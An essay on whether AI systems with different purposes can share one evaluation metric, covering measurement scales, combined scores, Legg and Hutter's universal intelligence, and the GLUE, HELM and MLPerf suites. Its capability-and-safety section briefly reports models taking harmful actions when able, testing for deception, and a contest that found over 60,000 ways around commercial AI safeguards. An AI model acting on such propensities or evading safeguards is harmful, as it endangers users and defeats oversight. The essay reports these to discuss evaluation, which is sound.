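# Whether AI systems with different purposes can share a common evaluation metric

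## What a common metric requires

An evaluation metric for artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that turns a system's observed behaviour into a number. Engineers usually choose a metric to suit the system's function, meaning what people built it or use it to do. This works well for comparing systems that do the same job. But researchers also want to know whether AI as a whole is becoming more capable, buyers want to know which systems use electricity efficiently, and lawmakers want safety thresholds that apply to more than one kind of product. These aims all require comparing scores from systems with different functions, and it isn't obvious that such comparisons can be meaningful.

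Chatbots, self-driving cars and speech recognisers are evaluated with different metrics. Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, ranks the underlying models by users' votes. According to its *FAQ*, a statistical method called Bradley–Terry turns the votes into ratings, much as chess results produce Elo ratings. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, counts crashes. It reports that over more than 220 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers in the same areas over the same period. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) sorts speech recognisers by word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, drops or adds per hundred words spoken. By March 2026 the leaderboard covered 86 systems, and the best averaged 5.42% on short English recordings.

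Chatbots are scored by votes, cars by crashes and speech recognisers by misheard words. The main obstacle to judging whether one system is better than another is that these are different things to count. Good chatbots also have high scores while good cars have low ones, but flipping a sign easily fixes that.

### Units, tests and rankings

People who ask for a common metric may want a common unit, a common test or a common ranking, and one of these can exist without the others.

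A common unit is one that can express the results of every system on the list, such as the minute or the watt-hour. The chatbot, the taxi and the recogniser all run on electricity, so they could be listed by how many watt-hours they use. The list wouldn't show which of them is wasteful, because the taxi uses electricity to travel and the recogniser uses it to produce transcripts.

A common test gives every system the same tasks and the same scoring rule. AI researchers call the fixed set of tasks a benchmark. Sharing a benchmark doesn't guarantee agreement about which system is best. Srivastav and colleagues measured the speed and errors of speech recognition systems on identical hardware. The most accurate system, Cohere Labs Transcribe, transcribed 525 seconds of audio per second. NVIDIA's FastConformer CTC Large transcribed 6,400, with an error rate of 8.96%. Someone with one court hearing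 to transcribe will prefer the first, but someone with ten years of call-centre recordings may well prefer the second. Accuracy rankings also change with the type of recording and the language. ElevenLabs Scribe v2 comes seventh on short English clips, but first on long English recordings and first across five other European languages.

A common ranking is a single order from best to worst. Arena produces one without a fixed test. People type in whatever they like, see two answers and pick the one they prefer, so the ranking reflects what those voters liked on the questions they happened to ask. A single order may not exist, however. Perrier (2025) points out in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that when one system is ahead on some tasks and behind on others, "at least as capable as" may not hold in either direction, and then no single scale can represent their capability.

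### What each kind of scale permits

The usual starting point for deciding what we can do with numbers once we have them is a classification by the psychologist S. S. Stevens. He wrote after a British committee had spent seven years failing to agree on whether anyone can measure human sensation. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) defined measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and worked out which statements each set of rules supports.

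An ordinal scale records only order. The Mohs scale runs from 1 for the softest minerals to 10 for the hardest, but the step from 9 to 10 needn't be the same increase in hardness as the step from 3 to 4. On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. Warming a room from 10 °C to 15 °C raises its temperature as much as warming it from 15 °C to 20 °C. But 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C, an example that *Measurement in Science* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, and 140 is not twice 86. A ratio scale has a true zero, so ratios stay the same when the unit changes. Two hours is twice one hour, and 120 minutes is twice 60 minutes.

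| Scale | Everyday example | Example from AI | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Place on a leaderboard | "better" |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius, calendar dates | Ability score from item response theory | "better by as much" |
| Ratio | Length of time, number of eggs | Energy use, training time | "twice as good", if the quantity is what one cares about |

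The AI examples are Perrier's. Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and the tests' difficulty together. Perrier treats such a score for AI as hypothetical, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has since fitted a similar one.

People most often go beyond what a scale supports when they average scores. Suppose two tests grade systems from 1 to 5, and the grades are only ordinal. System X gets 1 and 5, and system Y gets 2 and 3, so X leads with an average of 3 to Y's 2.5. If the five grades are renamed 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7, their order stays the same, but Y now leads with an average of 4.5 to X's 4. Neither set of labels is more correct, so X's lead came only from the choice of labels. Stevens knew that psychologists averaged ordinal data all the time, and he chose not to forbid it because it often led to useful results, but he urged caution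 about the conclusions.

The "if" in the table's last row also matters. A word error rate of 5% means half as many errors as 10%, but it means "twice as good at transcription" only if all errors matter equally, and a wrong drug name in a doctor's notes matters more than a missing "the". Arena's ratings have a similar limit. Under Bradley–Terry, each model has a strength, and the chance that a voter prefers it to a rival is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Ratings are a logarithm of strength, so only the gaps between them carry information, and adding 100 points to every model would change no prediction. Equal gaps therefore mean equal odds of winning a vote, but votes can't establish whether they also mean equal differences in usefulness.

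### Three questions about a combined score

Measuring each result on the right scale is not enough to justify combining them. Errors per hundred words and Waymo's incidents per million miles are both ratio-scale measures, but they can't be added together. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) separates three questions that arise when someone wants to rely on a score that merges several results.

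Components are commensurable if equal differences in their scores represent equal amounts of the same thing, so that adding them makes sense. Reynolds argues that putting a legal score and a mathematics score on a scale from zero to one changes the range of the numbers but doesn't make a gain of 0.05 the same improvement in both. Weighting the components equally doesn't solve this problem, and those whose scores vary more can still have more influence on the total.

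A common metric that combines component scores must specify whether a gain on one component can make up for a loss on another. An ordinary average allows this. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), a proposal for scoring progress towards artificial general intelligence, makes the amount of compensation adjustable. Its formula raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*-th root. For a system that scores 0.9 in one domain and 0.1 in another, *p* = 1 gives the ordinary average, 0.5. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, 0.3. As *p* approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, 0.1. That last version allows no compensation, and its practical drawback is that the total doesn't change until the weakest domain's score does.

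Reynolds calls a result projectible if it supports claims about cases nobody has tested. A model that passes a set of legal questions may be good at legal reasoning, or it may be good at answering legal questions when someone supplies the relevant texts. Both descriptions fit every item on the test. They lead to different predictions when a request requires the model to find the current law, and adding more questions of the same type won't show which description is right.

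Reynolds's worked example applies all three questions to one product. Its results are invented, so they are not evidence about any real tool. Employment lawyers at an Ontario firm are considering an assistant that searches a legal database and drafts one-page memos, which a lawyer then checks line by line. The underlying model scores high on a legal benchmark, but that benchmark gave it the texts instead of making it search for them. So the firm tests the assistant on 200 past requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice a dismissed employee should get. A memo counts as defective if a citation doesn't lead to a source, if a cited passage doesn't support the point attached to it, or if the memo omits an authority that controls the case. To approve a type of request, the firm wants 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of checked memos are defective.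 It also wants every citation in the final memos to lead to a source.

On termination clauses, one memo in 200 has a defect after checking and every citation is real, so the assistant passes. On notice periods, 18 memos in 200 have defects, and two citations to nonexistent sources get past the lawyers' review. Pooling the two types gives a defect rate of 4.75%, which describes neither and would lead the firm to reject a use that passed. The rule about citations is stricter than the rule about defects, because correct propositions elsewhere cannot offset a citation to a source that does not exist. Reynolds states clearly that this is a choice about which gains may offset which errors, and that no statistical method can make it. Review time is reported separately in minutes, because minutes and defects have no common scale. A later version of the model must be tested before it can be judged.

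The worry about untested cases also applies to real firms. Vendors had advertised legal research tools as free of hallucination (fabricated or unsupported output) because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues that found two of the leading products hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

### Whether "good" needs a noun

An argument in the philosopher Peter Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956) offers an older and more general reason to doubt that one metric could serve every system. Geach argued that "good", unlike "red", depends for its standard on the noun it describes. If one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together they know it is a red car. They could not learn that it is a good car by separately finding out that it is good and that it is a car. Different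 qualities make a knife and a stomach good, and someone who doesn't know what a hygrometer is for doesn't yet know what a good one would be. Geach thought some nouns, such as "thing" and "event", were too empty to carry any standard. The term "AI system" may also be too empty to carry one.

Geach compared "good" to "the square of" to explain how it can apply to different things without being ambiguous. The multiplier changes with the number being squared, but squaring is still a single rule with a definite result each time. By analogy, evaluators could apply one rule to all AI systems, such as "the share of its job that it does correctly", and let the job vary. This supports the idea of a common metric, but less than it first appears to. The squares of 2 and 3 are themselves numbers, so we can compare them. It is much less clear that the goodness of a knife and the goodness of a stomach can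 be measured on one scale.

General-purpose systems also challenge Geach's account. People can use a large language model for many tasks that nobody specified in advance, so no single job sets the standard for it, and all such models can take the same tests. They can take tests meant for specialised systems as well. Microsoft's Phi 4 Multimodal, a general model, came ninth on the short English speech test with an error rate of 6.02%, ahead of OpenAI's dedicated recogniser Whisper Large v3 at 7.44%. Quite different measures of these models also tend to agree. *Frontier Lag* (2026) found a correlation of 0.93 (1 would be perfect agreement) between Arena's ratings and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Reynolds cites an analysis by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models and 12 tests, in which models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others.

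This is strong evidence that language models' results have something in common, but it doesn't extend much beyond language models. A dedicated speech recogniser can't take most of Phi 4's tests, although Phi 4 can take the recogniser's, and neither system's results can be converted into crashes per million miles. Even among language models, the agreement may not last. Reynolds also reports a preliminary study by Krakauer of four benchmarks, in which a single underlying dimension accounted for 92% of the variation between models in 2023–2024 but only 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Four benchmarks are too few to establish whether there is a second dimension or what it is.

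### Capability and safety

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) defines a capability evaluation as one that measures what a system can and cannot do. A safety evaluation assesses what harm the system does or could do. Waymo's crash count covers harm that has already happened on real roads. The gravest harms people fear from chatbots mostly haven't happened, so evaluators have to look for them in advance, partly by testing capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge among the capabilities to test for, along with deception and psychological manipulation. A high score in chemistry can therefore be a good result in a capability evaluation and a bad one in a safety evaluation.

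What a system can do also differs from what it tends to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) divides safety assessments into those of capability and those of propensity. Propensity affects ordinary performance too. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that models with similar capabilities performed differently on tasks because of tendencies such as risk aversion. Arena ratings closely track a broad capability index, but *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models take harmful actions when they have the means, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between those ratings and safety. At least on that benchmark, general ability is a poor guide to propensity.

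The evidence also differs in kind. Waymo can count what happened over 220 million miles, while evaluators of a chatbot can count only the failures they provoke, and there may be many more. The Singapore document cites a competition whose participants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems, and it warns that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. Finding no failures in such a test is weaker evidence of safety than a long record of driving without serious crashes.

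## A formula for the intelligence of any agent

If every job sets its own standard, one way to compare systems is to test each of them on every job. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a formula that does this in theory. They wanted a single scale for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. An IQ score only places a person relative to other people, and the population of machines changes whenever the technology does, so they did not model their scale on IQ. They started from a sentence that sums up dozens of experts' definitions, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," and expressed each part of it mathematically.

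### The terms of the formula

An agent is anything that receives signals and sends signals back, and its environment is whatever it exchanges them with. In each round, the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In Legg and Hutter's example, someone tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many will land heads and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which is right half the time. With heavily biased coins, an agent that keeps track of the results will switch to "none" or "two". Nobody explains the goal to the agent, so it has to learn it from the rewards.

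The agent's score, Υ (upsilon), is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. The Σ adds up the results over every such environment that a computer could simulate, of which there are infinitely many.

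K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a particular computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a random string of the same length has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string is likely to produce it. The term 2^(−K(μ)) turns this length into a weight that halves with each extra bit.

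Infinitely many environments can't all have the same share of a finite total, so some must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, which is the correct answer on IQ tests, even though a polynomial that fits those four numbers equally well continues with 58. An agent that prefers simple explanations will do better, on average, if simple environments count for more.

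A single well-chosen environment could not replace the sum either. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) proves that if agents and environments are deterministic, then for any agent and any one environment, a second agent can earn the same reward by replaying the first agent's actions and ignoring everything it observes.

Legg and Hutter thought their measure was free of any particular purpose because it has no preferred goal. Each environment sets a goal through the rewards it gives, and every environment counts toward the score. One rewards winning at chess, and another rewards translating documents. The environments' weights come from the theory of computation, not from the habits of one culture or species. The agent's inner workings don't affect its score. An impossibly large table of ready-made answers would get the same score as a clever program that earned the same rewards.

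The formula makes two strong assumptions about how to combine results. It is a weighted sum, so a gain in one environment can make up for a loss in any other. Before weighting, it also treats half the available reward at chess as equal to half the available reward in a coin game, although capping both rewards at 1 doesn't make them comparable.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offered Υ as a definition and left building a practical test for later.

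### The choice of reference machine

The choice of reference machine, the computer that runs the descriptions, can change which agent scores higher. Suppose agent P earns a reward of 1 in environment A and 0 in environment B, and agent Q does the reverse. Consider only these two environments, with A taking 3 bits to describe and B taking 5. P scores 2^(−3), or 1/8, and Q scores 2^(−5), or 1/32, so P looks four times as intelligent. On a different reference machine with a built-in shortcut for B, B takes 3 bits and A takes 5. The two scores then swap, although neither agent has changed.

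Legg and Hutter knew about this problem and offered a partial defence. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it first runs a translator program, so changing the machine lengthens a description by at most the length of the translator. A few extra bits hardly affect the length of a million-bit description, but the formula puts that length in an exponent, so a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines, and admitted that nobody had found an elegant solution.

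A theoretical agent called AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score on the formula, provided that both use the same reference machine. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by its complexity and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run it. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how bad the results can be when the reference machines differ.

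They take any policy a computer could follow, however poor, and construct a reference machine that gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent deviates. An AIXI that uses this machine has good reason to comply, and while it complies it never sees evidence against this environment. It deviates only if it expects almost no reward from complying. So if the policy scores close to the minimum on an ordinary machine, AIXI will as well. In a task of predicting ones and zeros, a policy that gets every third digit right would limit AIXI to a third of the digits, which is worse than guessing at random.

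One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure, by choosing a machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward. AIXI then scores almost 0, and agents that start with a different action score almost 1. A similar choice of machine can give an agent that does nothing a score very close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

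It is hard to rule out such machines as unnatural, even if nobody would choose one and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, because "natural" is hard to define. One possible rule is that a machine must need only a short translator to run programs written for a familiar one, but this excludes less than one might hope. If the threat is to hold whenever obedience promises a reward above 0.001, the rigged machine needs only about ten extra bits to run ordinary programs. Somebody also still has to pick the familiar machine. Leike and Hutter describe an earlier attempt by Markus Müller to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, which ended in a proof that the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

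### A test on one simple machine

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) picked a simple machine, built a test on it and checked whether the results made sense. The machine runs BF, a programming language with only eight commands, plus one they added to produce random symbols. The test generates programs at random and treats each one as an environment. Every extra bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so random sampling gives shorter programs more weight without anyone having to calculate K. Each program reads the agent's actions and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. The test discards programs that run for too long, and it flips the sign of the rewards half the time so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

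Legg and Veness tested six agents. The simplest acted at random. The next tracked the average reward for each action and ignored its observations. Three were versions of Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns what each action is worth in each situation. The last, MC-AIXI, approximates AIXI. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in the order the researchers expected, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI ranked lower because it learns slowly, while the other agents kept their order. The choice of trial length can therefore also affect which agent scores highest.

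The order stayed the same after several small changes to the machine, such as a different number of symbols or a different arrangement of the output. This is some evidence against the worst fears about reference machines, but it is limited because these were all variants of one machine. Legg and Veness call their result a single data point, though they take some comfort from its being the first machine they tried. "Sensible behaviour" here means that the agents they already thought more intelligent scored higher. All six agents were programs for learning from rewards, so the experiment included nothing like a taxi or a speech recogniser.

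Legg and Veness discuss how the choice of reference machine affects the weight given to different environments. A machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists. One resembling Prolog, a language built around logical rules, would give more weight to environments with logical rules. A very simple machine would give more weight to small abstract puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. Legg and Veness suggest that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, because people want agents that can deal with real problems. This is sensible, but it bases the choice of machine on what the agents are for.

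Legg and Veness also mention a related test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, which drew its environments from small networks of randomly connected states. People did no better on it than a basic Q-learning program. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than they suit humans. If so, the designers' choice of environments contributed a lot to the tie.

### No free lunch, and the trouble with specialists

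Another objection is that no agent can be better than any other across all problems. It rests on Wolpert and Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors. An agent that always opens the left door and an agent that always opens the right door each win in one environment and lose in the other. Learning doesn't help, because for every environment where the past is a good guide, there is another where the next reward is the opposite of what an agent would predict from the past.

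Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem assumes equal weights and their formula doesn't use them. This is a correct reply to the theorem, but it also means that one agent counts as more intelligent than another only because the weights are unequal. The preference for simplicity isn't arbitrary, since science depends on it and the world seems orderly enough for it to work. But Occam's razor is a rule about what to believe. It treats simple environments as more probable before any evidence comes in, which doesn't make success in them more important than success at driving.

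Specialists score very low under this formula. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, earns a high reward in the chess environment. But chess takes many bits to describe, so the formula gives it a tiny weight, and Deep Blue does very badly at everything else. Legg and Hutter conclude that it scores below a very crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because that program can learn simple regularities in almost any environment.

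Alexander points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A computer needs 96 bits just to store the word "self-driving" in ordinary text. A realistic city takes far more bits to describe on any machine without a built-in traffic simulator. An environment of 200 bits has less than a billionth of a billionth of the weight of one with 100 bits, so halving or doubling the crash rate of a Waymo taxi would hardly change its universal intelligence.

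Legg and Hutter would accept a low score for Deep Blue, since they set out to measure generality. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers modified it. The low score correctly reflects this lack of adaptability. But the measure doesn't help someone compare two specialized systems, because their scores depend on how they handle tiny abstract games that neither was built to play.

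Alexander's own proposal ranks agents without giving them numerical scores. It treats each environment as a voter for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, and a rule decides which sets of environments are large enough to win the election. With finitely many voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that any rule meeting two modest conditions makes one voter a dictator. With infinitely many voters, non-dictatorial rules also exist, and each ranks every pair of agents. However, different rules can rank the same pair differently, and logicians have proved that nobody can write down an explicit example of the mathematical object that a non-dictatorial rule requires.

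### Dividing by resources

Universal intelligence doesn't account for how much computation an agent uses. As *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes, two agents that act identically get the same score even if one needs infinitely more computation to decide what to do. Legg and Hutter left this out on purpose. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They consider intelligence per unit of computation an important goal for engineers, but a different quantity from intelligence itself.

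Others think intelligence is a matter of efficiency. *Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes measuring an agent's results in bits. The method ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, then calculates the fraction that are at least as good as the one it achieved. The smaller that fraction, the harder it would be to do as well by chance. An agent that achieves the best of 1,024 outcomes has a fraction of 1 in 1,024, or 10 bits of optimisation power. One that only just gets into the top half has 1 bit. A follow-up post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, measures intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into building the system.

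The number of bits depends on how one counts the outcomes, so bits are less of a common unit than they look. A chess program that finds the best of 32 legal moves scores 5 bits. A speech recogniser that correctly transcribes a ten-word sentence, with 10,000 possible words at each position, has picked one sentence out of 10^40 and scores about 133 bits. Few people would conclude that transcribing the sentence takes more than 26 times as much ability as finding the best move. One reader of Yudkowsky's post complained more generally that the figure seemed to depend mostly on the size of the problem space.

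The result also depends on which preferences an observer attributes to the system. After thirty coin flips, anyone can suppose that a mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up and credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky's safeguard is to attribute a goal to a system only if doing so makes its future behaviour simpler to describe. This prevents the worst abuses, but someone still has to decide what the system is trying to do before the calculation can start.

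Dividing by resources makes the formula depend on the agent's purpose a second time. Computing time, memory, electricity and training data have no natural common unit, so someone must decide how to weigh them against each other to get a single ratio. A reader of a further post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, observed that something is a resource only if using it means giving up something else of value. What counts as a resource therefore depends on the agent's ultimate goal.

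The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes the choice of purpose an explicit input. His "pragmatic general intelligence", restated in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), is an agent's expected performance over goals drawn from one chosen probability distribution and environments drawn from another. Efficient pragmatic general intelligence also adjusts for the computing effort spent on each goal. Goertzel presents the idea as a slight generalisation of Legg and Hutter's, so their formula is a special case of his. Like Geach's "the square of", the definition has no value until someone supplies the input, which here is the pair of distributions. An evaluator who draws mostly taxi journeys and an evaluator who draws mostly court hearings would use the same definition and get different rankings.

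François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a scope of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience and how far the tasks require it to generalise. High skill alone proves little about intelligence, because developers can give a program almost any skill by building in enough knowledge or training it on enough examples. Under Chollet's definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and go through similar experience, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. This improves comparisons between learners, because a developer can't get a high score just by using more data. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that.

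Chollet says that any measure of intelligence depends on a scope of application. For general AI, he recommends the human scope, with human-like starting knowledge. This allows a comparison between two systems learning the same range of tasks. It doesn't settle how to compare a system learning to drive with one learning to transcribe, unless the chosen scope includes both.

### The 2026 critique

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) reviews six families of definition and finds none satisfactory as it stands. Chen objects that definitions like Legg and Hutter's set too low a bar by treating adaptation to many environments as intelligence. Some viruses infect several species, and tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, but hardly anyone calls them intelligent. This objection may be unfair to Legg and Hutter's formula, which also requires an agent to learn from rewards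 in environments quite unlike any that a tardigrade has met. Chen's practical objection is harder to answer. Nobody can list every environment, so any real test uses a sample of them, and the sample's bias affects the result.

Rewards are harder to compare when one of the agents is a person. In a puzzle game that Chen imagines as a test, the AI system plays only for points, while the human may give up some points to enjoy the game more. The human's lower score would then reflect a different goal as well as any difference in ability.

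Chen's treatment of Chollet is less reliable. Chen says learning efficiency assumes unlimited data and computing power, whereas Chollet wants measures to control for experience because unlimited experience can produce skill without intelligence. But Chen also gives an example that does raise a problem for learning efficiency as a measure. One student learns quickly until she has mastered 90% of a subject and then slows down. Another starts slowly but learns the last 10% faster than she does. Which of them learns more efficiently depends on how much of the subject you need them to know.

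Some researchers reject the separation between an agent and its goals that all these formulas rely on. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a survey, treats a system's purpose as what the whole system does, and argues that having a particular body already implies certain goals. On that view, one cannot separate a taxi's ability from its purpose and compare that ability with a chatbot's.

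Chen still believes that a universal definition of intelligence is possible, and proposes defining it as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from those predictions. Prediction alone isn't enough, because two people may both foresee rain but only one may take an umbrella. That person is more intelligent by Chen's definition, but only if we assume that both wanted to stay dry.

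## GLUE, HELM and MLPerf: averaging results across tasks

Nobody can test a system in every environment, so evaluators run a manageable set of benchmarks, called a benchmark suite, and report the results together. They then have to decide whether to combine the results into an aggregate score, one number for the whole suite. GLUE averages the task scores. HELM originally counted how often each model outscored the others, and later switched to an average. MLPerf deliberately gives no overall score.

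### What each suite reports

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), released in 2018, has nine tasks in English, such as judging whether a film review is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another. Its leaderboard ranked models by the plain average of their task scores. Most of these scores were accuracies, but a few were correlation coefficients. Random guessing gets about 50% accuracy on a yes-or-no task and a correlation of about 0, so a ten-point gain didn't mean the same thing on every task, but the average counted it the same. Models overtook the human baseline within about a year, and a harder successor, SuperGLUE, came out in 2019. As of 2026, GLUE is obsolete for leading models, though its old results are still useful to researchers who study benchmarks.

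Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) in November 2022. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) says the plan was to test every language model the team could access on a representative set of tasks, called scenarios. Besides accuracy, the team planned to measure calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They ranked models by mean win rate, the chance that a model scores higher than a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen scenario. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the project since June 1, 2026. The code and leaderboards remain online, but no new evaluations will be added.

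MLPerf compares computers rather than models. A consortium of companies and universities created it to measure how fast different chips and software handle AI workloads. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng et al., 2019) describes the half of the suite that covers training. The score on each workload is the time a computer needs to train a specified model to a specified quality. Timing starts when the computer first accesses the data and stops when, for example, an image classifier gets 74.9% of its test images right, or a Go program predicts 40% of professional players' moves. The quality targets are necessary because some shortcuts speed up every step of training but produce a worse model. Training times also vary by chance, so each submitter trains the model several times, and the organisers drop the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest.

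MLPerf's organisers average results only over repeated runs of one workload. Mattson and colleagues give two reasons for not averaging across workloads. First, an overall score must weight each workload, and MLPerf's users and their applications are too varied for one set of weights to represent them all. Second, an overall score is less meaningful when a company leaves out some workloads, which it may have good reason to do. Some models fail to train at the batch sizes that the largest machines need, and some chipmakers target only certain applications.

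Reddi, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark*, give much the same reasons for the other half of the suite, which measures how fast computers run trained models. Its results don't share a unit, because the metric is delay for autocomplete on a phone, queries per second for a translation website and total throughput for sorting a photo collection. The right balance between quality and cost also varies. Reddi and colleagues think it prudent to give up 1% of accuracy for a 50% lower cost when finding cat photos, but risky when detecting pedestrians.

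MLPerf's training results are all times, but the organisers declined to combine them despite having a common unit. The sum of the times for training a translator and a Go program matters only to somebody who wants both, and few people do. MLCommons, which now runs MLPerf, was still publishing new rounds in late 2025, and by then the training workloads included large language models.

### Averaging ratios of times

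Combining a set of times into one figure requires choosing a type of average, and that choice can determine which system ranks first. Suppose system X takes 10 seconds on task 1 and 40 seconds on task 2, while system Y takes 20 seconds on each. Engineers often divide each time by a reference system's time on the same task, so that long tasks don't dominate the average.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
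|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y's time divided by X's | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| X's time divided by Y's | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |

The arithmetic mean makes Y look 25% slower when X is the reference, and X look 25% slower when Y is. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, gives a more extreme case in which each of two computers comes out 5.05 times as fast as the other. This happens because being ten times slower on a task adds 9 to a running-time ratio of 1, while being ten times faster subtracts only 0.9, so the system that isn't the reference tends to look worse.

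Philip Fleming and John Wallace argued in 1986 that people should use the geometric mean for normalised results. The geometric mean of *n* ratios is the *n*-th root of their product. Here 2 × 0.5 is 1, so X and Y tie whichever of them is the reference. Dividing all the times on a task by the same number changes every system's geometric mean by the same factor, so the choice of reference can't change the order. The reference can also be left out, since the geometric mean of 10 and 40 is 20, the same as for 20 and 20.

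The geometric mean still makes an assumption about weights. A halved time on one task cancels a doubled time on any other, however long the tasks are and however often anyone runs them. X and Y have equal geometric means, but someone who runs each task once waits 50 seconds with X and 40 with Y. The total times are equal only for someone who runs task 1 exactly twice as often as task 2. Someone who runs task 1 ten times for every run of task 2 waits 140 seconds with X and 220 with Y, and should clearly buy X. *Choosing the Right Mean* recommends weighting the tasks by the real workload instead. This gives a total in seconds and needs no reference system, but it requires knowing the workload.

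Designers also weight the average by choosing which tasks to include, even when they don't mean to. If they add a third task on which X and Y each take as long as they did on task 1, X's geometric mean falls to about 16 seconds while Y's stays at 20.

### Win rates and the model that nobody would choose

HELM's mean win rate avoids the problem of different scales because it uses only the order of the models on each scenario. Relabelling a test's grades can change which model has the higher average score, but it can't change the mean win rate if the models stay in the same order.

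A model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose model A wins task 1 and model B wins task 2, so each has a win rate of 0.5. Then someone adds model C, which comes second on task 1 and last on task 2. A now has three wins out of four, or 0.75, because it beats both rivals on task 1 and C on task 2. B stays at 0.5, because it beats both rivals on task 2 but neither on task 1. Adding C puts A in the lead, even though C is worse than A at both tasks and neither A nor B has changed. A's developer could produce this result by entering a slightly weaker version of A.

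Xu, Mai and Liang (2025), in *HELM Capabilities*, abandoned the mean win rate partly because it depends on which other models are in the comparison. Their new leaderboard ranked 22 models by mean score on five scenarios, which cover general knowledge, graduate-level reasoning, following instructions, dialogue and olympiad mathematics. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* leaderboard (December 2025) also reports mean scores.

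The other reason was that tiny differences in score can reverse ranks. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, HELM gave GPT-4o a score of 0.712, just behind three models with 0.719, 0.729 and 0.733. HELM used 1,000 of the test's questions, so 22 more correct answers would have taken GPT-4o past all three. Its accuracy would rise by only 0.022, but its win rate on the test would rise by at least 0.14, because it would beat at least three more of its 21 rivals. A different sample of 1,000 questions could change its accuracy that much by chance.

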